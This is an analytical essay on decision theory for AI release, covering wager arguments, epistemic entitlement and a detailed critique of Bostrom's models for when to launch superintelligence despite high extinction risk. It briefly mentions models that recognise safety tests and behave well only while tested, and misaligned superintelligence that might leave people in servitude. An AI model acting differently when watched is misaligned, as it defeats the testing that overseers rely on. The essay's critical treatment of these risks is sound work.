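Reichenbach's argument supports too many methods to help much with a release decision. For example, an odd rule might add 50 divided by the number of trials to the observed failure rate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, ordinary induction estimates a failure rate of 0% and the odd rule estimates 5%. After a million such trials, the odd rule's estimate falls to 0.005%. Both methods find the true rate in the long run, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either. But a developer who tolerates at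 most a 3% rate of bad answers would, after 1,000 trials without a failure, approve the system under ordinary induction and reject it under the odd rule.

Crispin Wright takes the idea further in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), where he discusses *cornerstones*, claims on which a whole area of belief depends. If people had no warrant for thinking that there is a material world, for example, they couldn't rationally claim warrant for a belief about the furniture. Sceptics argue that any evidence for a cornerstone would already take it for granted. Wright replies that this shows only that people can't get evidence for the cornerstone. They might still have *entitlement*, a rational warrant to accept a claim without evidence that it is true.

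One kind of wager argument, *strategic entitlement*, relies on dominance. Imagine a castaway with nothing to eat except an unfamiliar fruit. He will starve unless he eats it. Eating it will save him if it is edible and kill him if it is poisonous, but he would have died anyway. So he does at least as well by trusting that the fruit is edible, whether or not it is. Wright suggests that people may be entitled to trust certain basic assumptions for a similar reason.

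The castaway has an excellent reason to eat the fruit, but he has learned nothing about whether it is poisonous. Carrie Jenkins makes a similar objection to Wright's entitlements. She examines several defenses of the claim that they make acceptance rational for someone seeking the truth, and concludes that none succeeds. Moretti, in *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory*, doubts that strategic entitlement can serve the purpose Wright gives it.

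In *Entitlement, value and rationality*, Pedersen considers a reply that makes true belief, rather than survival, the prize of the wager. Trusting a cornerstone assumption may then promote something of value to an inquirer, so the reason for trusting it would no longer be merely practical. Pedersen finds both the dominance and expected-value versions of this reply flawed and develops an alternative. One problem with the dominance version is that false beliefs also matter. If nature had no stable patterns, someone who trusted induction would have many false beliefs that someone who suspended judgment would have avoided. Even if some version of the reply works, it shows that trusting the assumption is a reasonable way to seek the truth, without making the assumption more likely to be true.

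A developer who relies on safety tests assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, discusses conditions that a person can't doubt without also doubting a method of inquiry or the significance of its results. For example, a zoo visitor who identifies zebras by sight assumes that they aren't cleverly disguised mules. But the developer can hardly claim to be entitled to their assumption without evidence. On Wright's account, people lose their entitlement to such an assumption if they have sufficient reason to doubt it, and some models are known to recognise tests. Researchers can also investigate how often a particular model does this, whereas nobody can check that there is a material world without relying on their own experience.

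Wright adds that a visitor who claims to *know* that the animals are zebras can't dismiss the question of whether they are disguised mules. She has to say that she takes them not to be disguised, or qualify her claim. By the same reasoning, a developer who announces that tests show a system is safe should tell the public whether the tests resemble real use.

### Pascal's arguments applied to a release

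Wager arguments for the claim "this system is safe enough to release" run into different problems depending on which of Pascal's arguments they follow.

The dominance argument fails because a release can do harm. With the stakes used so far, withholding the system is worth 0, while releasing it is worth +1 if it works and −30 if it fails, so neither option dominates. A developer might answer that rivals will release equally dangerous systems anyway, so the public has nothing to lose. But releasing would dominate only if the developer's own release added no harm in any possible case. The developer is in the castaway's position only if withholding the system is sure to be at least as bad as a failed release, which is roughly the situation that Nick Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence describes.

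The expected-value argument can work if the stakes are finite and someone has estimated the probability of failure. Pascal's method of assigning equal probabilities when nothing is known can't replace that estimate, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. A developer who knows nothing about a system might give "safe" and "unsafe" 50% each, but dividing the possibilities into "safe", "helps with cyberattacks" and "helps with biological weapons" would make the chance that it is unsafe two in three. With an actual estimate, the wager is the same as the threshold calculation and is only as reliable as the estimate.

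The infinite argument gives a developer no reason to release a system now rather than test it first. Suppose the developer believes that an advanced system might end disease and poverty for every future generation, and gives this infinite value. Any positive chance of that outcome would then seem to justify release, even alongside a 99% chance of some finite disaster, so the developer would not need to estimate the probability. But Hájek's coin toss objection applies here too. If the developer waits ten years, there is still some chance that the system will eventually be released and bring the same benefits, so waiting also has infinite expected value.

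Even someone who rejects this way of valuing the future will get infinite expected values if they admit a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem "Pascal's Revenge". Anyone who wants to keep comparing options by expected value therefore has good reason not to assign infinite value to any outcome.

### The opposite wager

People have also used infinite stakes to argue against new technologies. In the 1970s, some opponents of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, wanted a total ban if there was any possibility, however small, of creating a bacterium against which humans would be helpless. Hájek and Jackson describe a similar argument by Derek Leben that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh its benefits because it might lead to an infinite loss.

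If a possible infinite gain justifies releasing a system, a possible infinite loss justifies withholding it by the same reasoning. Counting both gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the calculation provides no basis for choosing. This is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, except that the objector to the wager has to posit a rival god, while the people who expect the most from advanced AI often already fear the most from it.

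In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas offered a way to break the tie. When a technology might end human life or permanently ruin it, he wanted decision-makers to give the worse prognosis priority over the better one. His reasons do not depend on infinite values. He argued that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, and that nobody has the right to bet humanity's existence, however good the odds.

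Jonas's rule is most convincing when the benefits can wait and the harm would be permanent. It works less well when doing nothing could also be catastrophic. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing human extinction, and withholding it leaves a 1% chance of extinction from a pandemic that the system would have prevented. The worst prognosis is the same for both options, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing the probabilities favours withholding the system, and would favour release if the figures were reversed. The rule also needs some test of which prognoses to take seriously, because an imaginative person can connect almost any invention with a catastrophe. It doesn't cover ordinary losses, such as those of a lender whose software turns down good customers.

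### A reason to act at an unchanged probability

Suppose a wager argument for releasing a system succeeds. The stakes are finite, careful testing gives a failure probability of 2%, and no form of delay or limited release would do better. If success brings a gain of 1 and failure a loss of 30, release has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.60, or +0.38. The developer then has a good reason to release the system, and may accept "this system is safe enough to release" as a premise in planning the launch. It could also adopt a general policy of releasing systems under these conditions.

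The failure probability is still 2%. If fifty developers each released such a system and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one serious failure would be about 64%. People who plan for emergencies, set insurance premiums or decide how closely to monitor the system should all use the 2% figure. A safety case that cites the value of the release as evidence that the system is safe makes the same mistake as treating the castaway's hunger as evidence that the fruit is edible.

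A wager can also stop being worthwhile after the developer has acted on it. If the first month of use raises the estimated probability of failure over the remaining period from 2% to 4%, and the remaining stakes are the same, keeping the system available has an expected value of −0.24. The developer should withdraw the system if it still can.

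## The argument for launching superintelligence despite a high risk

Expected-value reasoning can justify a release with a 2% chance of failure when the stakes are finite. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to much higher risks. In its simplest model, launching *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses human abilities, would raise the life expectancy of people now alive even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom is a philosopher known for arguing that humanity should try hard to avoid extinction, so the paper surprised readers who knew his earlier work.

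### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient may live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery could kill him at once, but if it works he will have many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which some critics of AI development have used, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home in good health. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within a few decades if nothing changes. Superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so holding it back could lead to avoidable deaths, much as holding back good driverless cars does.

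The comparison to heart surgery leaves out that everyone would have this operation at the same time. If a million heart patients each take a 50% risk of death, about half a million survive, along with everyone who didn't need surgery. If humanity takes that risk together, there is a 50% chance that nobody survives and nobody is ever born again. Each person's chance of survival is the same in both cases, and Bostrom's models evaluate the choice by how long and how well people now alive can expect to live.

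Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence despite a high risk depends on a *person-affecting* perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* perspective also considers everyone who might exist later. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work, and adds that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Where the 97% comes from

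The simple model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 more years to live on average. Bostrom bases this on a global life expectancy at birth of about 73 years and a median age of a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average.

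If a launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, life expectancy after the decision to launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years when

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

The earlier threshold formula, B/(B + L), gives the same answer with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The possible gain here is 34 times the possible loss, whereas in the release example the possible loss was 30 times the gain.

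Just below the threshold, the advantage of launching is small. If launching carries a 97% risk that everyone dies at once, life expectancy is 42 years, only two more than without superintelligence.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. If people face a constant yearly risk of death m, they live for 1/m years on average. Call this risk m0 before superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, which gives

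x < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0).

If life after a launch were twice as good as well as much longer, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life matters more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, and if it added 5 years, the threshold would be 11%.

On his website, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on a discussion forum calls this "plausible" instead. "Plausible" seems more accurate, because the result depends so heavily on an assumed medical breakthrough.

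The 97% applies to the risk of extinction. Bostrom thinks people could tolerate an even higher chance of building a *misaligned* superintelligence, one with aims that conflict with human interests, because such a system might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, the tolerable chance could plausibly be as high as 100%. But this assumes the survivors also get the long and healthy lives, which seems optimistic if the system in charge gives no weight to their welfare.

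### How long to wait

Launching superintelligence at a very high risk can be better than never launching it and still be much worse than waiting. At a 95% risk, an immediate launch gives a life expectancy of 70 years, compared with 40 years if superintelligence is never launched. But if safety research reduces the remaining risk by 10% each year, launching after about 15 years gives a life expectancy of nearly 790 years.

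Bostrom's timing model weighs the deaths that occur during a delay against the reduction in risk. If the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people lose a long life. The two effects almost cancel out, and the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points and only about 1.25% of people lose a long life, so waiting is clearly better.

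Let r be the continuous rate at which the risk falls, which is about 0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk is no higher than

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The table gives this level for several rates of safety progress, with the best delay for three initial risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
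|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting makes the launch hardly any safer, while people continue to die. When it is very fast, the risk drops to an acceptable level within months. Intermediate rates favour the longest delays, because waiting helps but takes a long time to do so. In this model, an early launch therefore does not indicate that the risk is low. With an initial risk of 50%, if the risk falls by 1% a year, the best time to launch is immediately, at the full 50% risk. If it falls by 99% a year, the best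 time is within a year, when the risk is about 0.5%.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, the model gives a year of life in the 31st century the same value as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a *discount rate*, which lowers the value of a year of life the further away it is. At a fairly ordinary rate of 3% a year, the expected 1,400 years count as about 33, and the 40 years without superintelligence count as about 18. The threshold for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44%.

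He then assumes that life after a launch would be twice as good, which raises the threshold again, to about 72%. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns: an extra ten years matters less to someone who expects to live for 1,390 than to someone who expects to live for 30, and few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying. He therefore raises the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life to the power of 0.74, based on studies of how people value longer lives. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long would then be only about 14 times as valuable.

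The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for an initial risk of 50%.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

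The recommended delay barely depends on these assumptions when safety research makes good progress. It ranges from zero to 29 years when progress is slow, so in that case the model gives little guidance to anyone unsure about the assumptions. Even with diminishing returns, the risk remaining at the best time to launch is 20.6% if the risk falls by 10% a year and 47.9% if it falls by 1% a year.

Discounting can also favour an earlier launch. If life after a launch would be twice as good as now, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay at 10% progress from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner. If life would be no better, the same change lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years.

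Making success more attractive strengthens the case for launching sooner only up to a point. Even if life after a launch were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate who faced a 50% risk falling by 10% a year should still wait about three and a half years, because the delay would improve their chance of getting that life at all.

### A fast approach and a short pause

Safety research will probably progress at an uneven rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before anyone has built the system, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

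In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is available today, and research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the precise lengths mostly reflect Bostrom's assumptions about that rate, though the general lesson, that people should wait while research is reducing the risk especially quickly, is sensible. With an initial risk of 50%, launching after 1.3 years still has about a 26% chance of killing everyone.

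He also asks whether people should try to build the system sooner. Suppose building it would normally take ten years, and safety improved by 5% a year during that time. An initial risk of 50% would fall to about 30% by the time the system was ready, and to about 16% after a 1.3-year pause. If developers could have the system immediately, they would do better under the model to take that option and launch after the same pause. People would then get superintelligence ten years earlier, at a 26% risk instead of 16%.

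Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Competition already pushes developers to move quickly, but a pause requires them to hold back when a launch is most tempting. The case for speed depends on their being able to pause later. Without a pause in this scenario, they would launch at a 50% risk if they had rushed, compared with 30% if they had taken the full ten years.

He finds a pause most appealing when the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, because it would end by itself when they catch up. But he estimates that any current lead is a matter of months, which may be too short for the pauses his model recommends. A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, but he worries that either could push the work into military or secret programmes, or become permanent.

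Safety tests can improve the decision too. In Bostrom's model of testing, nobody knows the initial risk, and a system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. In the scenario just described, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in the middle years, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because encouraging results lead to earlier launches. The model doesn't cover systems that recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

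### Who would gain from an early launch

Old and sick people have less time to wait than young and healthy people. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the undiscounted timing formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain.

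Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He finds that although the populations of poor countries are younger, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The result could change if a long life isn't worth much more than a normal one. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that age. The old would then gain little from a launch and the young could lose a great deal, so the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that very old people value another year, but it is weak evidence about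 how much anyone would value another thousand years.

### Binder's model of human survival

Binder's earlier model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), addresses a similar question for humanity as a whole. According to Bostrom's summary, it weighs the risk of some other disaster during a delay against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk of other disasters.

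Waiting a year to launch superintelligence raises the chance that the launch goes well, but another disaster could destroy humanity during that year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the relative increase in the chance of success is larger than the probability of such a disaster.

Bostrom's formula has nearly the same form, but the harm from delay is very different. In his model, about 2.5% of people die each year before a launch. Those deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, because other people are born. If only humanity's survival matters and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, then with an initial launch risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years, by which time the launch risk is below 1%. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with the same initial risk and progress, the best delay is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 19%. Most of the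 urgency in his paper therefore comes from counting individual deaths instead of the survival of humanity. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective if they make extinction less likely.

### Whether a 97% risk is acceptable

A reader of the paper objected to the simple model by describing another deal. Instead of taking a 97% chance that everyone dies, humanity could kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The model treats the two deals as equally good, and Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Most people would find the second deal horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children.

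He replied that the model was meant to show only that launching at any risk below 97% would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include considerations that this one leaves out. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected outcomes were the same.

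The reply is right about what the calculation proves, but the paper's wording encourages the misunderstanding. Bostrom's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting" in the abstract. As the same reader pointed out, the later models don't remove the problem. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the optimal launch in the timing model still carries a 32% risk.

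### People who do not exist yet

The restriction to people now alive has attracted the most criticism. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out the consequences of each part separately is useful. One participant replied that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

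Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic accepted that people care less about future generations, but replied that this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. A politician who learned that everyone had become infertile would consider it a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive could expect a happy life.

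The critic's argument seems stronger, because even modest concern for future generations justifies a much later launch. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for people now alive is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19% and their life expectancy would be about 910 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, leaving more than 800 years, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

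Häggström's criticism in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) is more personal. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present reckless recommendations as merely the results of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, so the restriction is no evidence of bad faith. But readers who remember only the surgery comparison will miss that it depends on counting only existing people.

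### What people want besides longer lives

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He likened the analysis to a social planner deciding on an operation while treating the patient's wishes as irrelevant. Bostrom replied that the patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs.

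Bostrom argues that the effects of concern for family on when people want a launch roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This may be true among people now alive, but, as Häggström points out, it doesn't address concern for those not yet born. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks it would be paternalistic to impose the risk on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, and he would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

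Häggström notes that in Bostrom's models, an immediate launch is sometimes the best choice at a 95% risk. This happens only when people don't discount the future at all and safety research makes no progress. Kulveit worried that people would quote such results without the conditions, to support a general feeling that faster is better. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

### Whether the benefits would arrive

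The simple model assumes that a successful launch gives everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Suppose instead that the medical breakthrough has only a 10% chance of happening, and that otherwise people live 40 more years, as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the threshold falls from 97% to 77%. That is still high, so doubts about the medicine alone don't defeat the argument.

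Unequal access is a more serious problem. If the breakthrough is certain but only a tenth of people ever receive the treatment, the average is again 176 years and the threshold is again 77%. But the other nine-tenths face the same risk of dying and gain nothing, so any launch leaves them worse off. The argument that an early launch would help the worst off depends on their getting the treatment.

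The model also assumes that failure means death and nothing worse. Several readers feared that superintelligence might instead leave many people in permanent servitude. If a tenth of failures led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the threshold would be 88%. It would fall much further if such outcomes were common.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to extend life, and Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough by other means would make longer delays worthwhile. In the scenario where the best pause at a 50% risk was 1.3 years, it rises to 6.3 years if the death rate before launch falls to the level he expects afterwards, and to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results assume that without superintelligence people would go on dying at today's rate. This assumption favours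 an early launch, though by how much depends on medical progress that nobody can predict well.

### If safety research stalls

One reader asked whether the timing model might recommend the same delay every year and so postpone the launch forever. It doesn't if research goes as expected. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the recommended delay is 9.4 years at first and 8.4 years a year later, when the risk is 45%.

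But suppose a year passes and researchers have learned nothing useful. The risk is still 50%, and a planner who expects 10% progress from now on will again want to wait 9.4 years. This could continue indefinitely. If the planner stops expecting progress, the best choice depends on the discount rate. Without discounting, the best choice is to launch immediately at a 50% risk. With a 3% rate and no improvement in the quality of life, the best choice is to never launch, because the risk is above the 44% threshold.

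Bostrom also recognises that people may keep putting off a launch, as a swimmer keeps putting off a jump into cold water. His models don't show how to distinguish this procrastination from a justified wait for research that is running late. A planner could decide in advance when to review the expected rate of progress and what evidence would count as progress. Without such a rule, an optimistic forecast could justify endless delay or, if it concerned the promised safety windfall, a reckless rush to build the system.

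### A wager with an unknown probability

Bostrom's argument is an expected-value wager with finite stakes. Unlike Pascal's wager, it doesn't need an infinite prize, and people have something to lose, because a launch could deprive them of the 40 years they would otherwise have. The conclusion depends on the probability of disaster, which the argument doesn't supply. Bostrom gives results for initial risks from 1% to 99%, and in the model with safety tests he assumes that seven values in that range are equally likely.

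Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so there is no record of earlier outcomes like the survival figures a heart surgeon can give a patient. The value of success is not evidence that a launch would succeed.

A rough estimate of the risk may be enough to choose between launching now and never launching, because on the simple model launching is better at any risk below 97%. It is much less helpful for deciding when to launch. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, a planner who believes the initial risk is 20% will launch after eight months. If the initial risk is really 80%, the planner should have waited nearly 14 years, and the launch will have about a 75% chance of killing everyone.

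## Small probabilities, total loss and aversion to risk

Bostrom treats the death of everyone like any other loss, multiplying it by its probability and weighing it against the gains. This is easy to defend for ordinary losses, because someone who makes many such choices can expect the good and bad results to average out. But after extinction, nobody can make later choices that offset the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the theory that rational people maximise expected utility, which is expected value with outcomes scored by how much a person prefers them. The two most relevant here are outcomes of unlimited value and aversion to risk.

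### A tiny chance of a vast outcome

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a choice it calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to researchers who have a tiny chance of discovering how to sustain infinitely many happy lives in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

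In expected-value reasoning, a large enough finite prize can make up for a tiny probability, as the infinite prize does in Pascal's wager. Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the claim that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good.

The same reasoning about losses would rule out almost any release. If a failed release did a trillion times as much harm as a successful one did good, release would be justified only if the probability of failure were below about one in a trillion, and no test could show that a system was that safe. Häggström considers a new model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected death toll is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people might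 live on Earth in future. Including them raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives.

Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive. With the largest estimates of the future population, even a 10^-30 chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths, and he thinks his chance of starting a global catastrophe is higher than 10^-30 whenever he crosses a street.

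A decision involves a tiny probability if it is very unlikely to make a difference, however likely the disaster itself is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and one small company's release would raise this by one in a billion. The company's decision involves a tiny probability, even though the disaster does not. If the release would instead add two percentage points to the risk, the decision would not involve a tiny probability.

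### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Avoiding fanaticism has a drawback, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates with a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra years, and he dies that night.

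Each swap looks like a good deal, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles must accept one of three unattractive results:

- *Recklessness*: a sure good, however great, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of something vast enough. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
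- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Timidity has strange consequences, although it may sound like ordinary prudence and follows if there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose a rescue plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version has the same chance of success and saves 10,000 people, except that in one out of 100 successes the equipment malfunctions and only 999 survive. This version is clearly better. The next version is better again, usually saving 100,000 people if it succeeds, and 998 if the equipment malfunctions. After a thousand such steps, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and saves nobody if the equipment malfunctions. Timidity implies that, in some case like this, the original plan is at least as good as the final one, even though every step was an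 improvement.

A limit on value would also make decisions depend on distant events. If enough good things had happened long ago in other galaxies, the universe might already be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and he distrusts the intuition against it. He cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people misjudge a 1% risk this badly, their reactions to a one-in-a-trillion chance are poor evidence. That weakens the case against fanaticism and, equally, any confidence that the devil's later swaps are good deals.

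### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, to avoid recklessness. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019), he argues that people who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and close to death, because they live only once and not long enough for their unlikely gambles to average out.

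Wilkinson replies that this may be sensible for someone planning her own life, but the fate of the world depends on countless decisions by many people. If they all take long shots with a high expected value, some will eventually succeed. This reply is reasonable for small chances of a great benefit, but it works badly for risks of extinction, because after one failure nobody is left to make the remaining decisions.

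Monton's rule also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of failure, made up of 500 different failures with a 0.01% chance each. A developer who ignores every outcome less likely than 0.1% will ignore all 500 and conclude that the system can't fail.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called *tail discounting*. The developer ranks the outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the extremes at each end whose combined probability is below the cutoff, except to break ties. Most of the 500 failures would then count, but the developer would still ignore roughly the ten worst.

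Neither version helps with a failure probability of several per cent. To ignore a 5% chance of failure, the developer would need a cutoff above 5%, and a patient with the same cutoff would ignore a 5% chance of dying in surgery. Even a much lower cutoff is dangerous if people apply it to each use separately, because small chances of failure add up over many uses.

### Giving more weight to the worse outcome

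A developer can take a 2.5% risk seriously and still disagree with someone else about how much weight it deserves. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends her theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* against two critics. According to the theory, a rational person's choices depend on how much she values each outcome, how likely she thinks it is, and how much weight she gives to worse outcomes compared with better ones.

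The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. It multiplies the improvement by r(q) instead of by q, the probability of doing at least that well. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. For a release that gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, the formula is

value = −L + r(1 − p) × (B + L).

If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected value. Buchak gives the example of Rhoda, a risk-averse person whose function is r(q) = q². She in effect values an option at the average result of the worse of two independent attempts, since both succeed with probability (1 − p)².

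Suppose the failure probability is 2.5%, with the usual gain of 1 and loss of 30. The expected value is 0.975 − 0.75, or about +0.23, which favours release. Rhoda squares 0.975 to get about 0.951, and her value is

−30 + 0.951 × 31 ≈ −0.53,

so she withholds the system. She would release it only if (1 − p)² were greater than 30/31, which requires a failure probability below about 1.6%. That is half the ordinary threshold of 3.2%, because squaring roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of failure.

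Rhoda doesn't always prefer to hold a system back. Suppose that without the system there is a 2% chance of some other disaster that also loses 30, and that the system would prevent it. Withholding is then worth −30 + 0.98² × 30, or about −1.19, so she prefers release, at −0.53. Aversion to risk favours withholding only if withholding is the safer option. Beckstead and Thomas point out that aversion to risk also doesn't prevent fanaticism. Rhoda gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of one in a trillion, but a large enough prize still outweighs any sure good.

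The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that Rhoda can end up worse off by her own standards when she makes several decisions in a row. Suppose Rhoda must choose between releasing a plain version of a system, which is worth 1, and an extended version. There is an 11% chance that customers will need the extra features. If they don't, the extended version is also worth 1. If they do, it has a 10 in 11 chance of being worth 2 and a 1 in 11 chance of being worth 0.

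Rhoda values the extended version at 0.99, so she prefers the plain one. If she learned that customers needed the features, she would value the extended version at about 1.65 and switch. Somebody offers her a survey that would reveal what customers need, along with a gift worth 0.005 for accepting it. Rhoda foresees that she might switch, which makes accepting worth about 0.995 to her now, so she turns down both the survey and the gift. Yet she could have accepted both, kept the plain version anyway, and ended up with 1.005.

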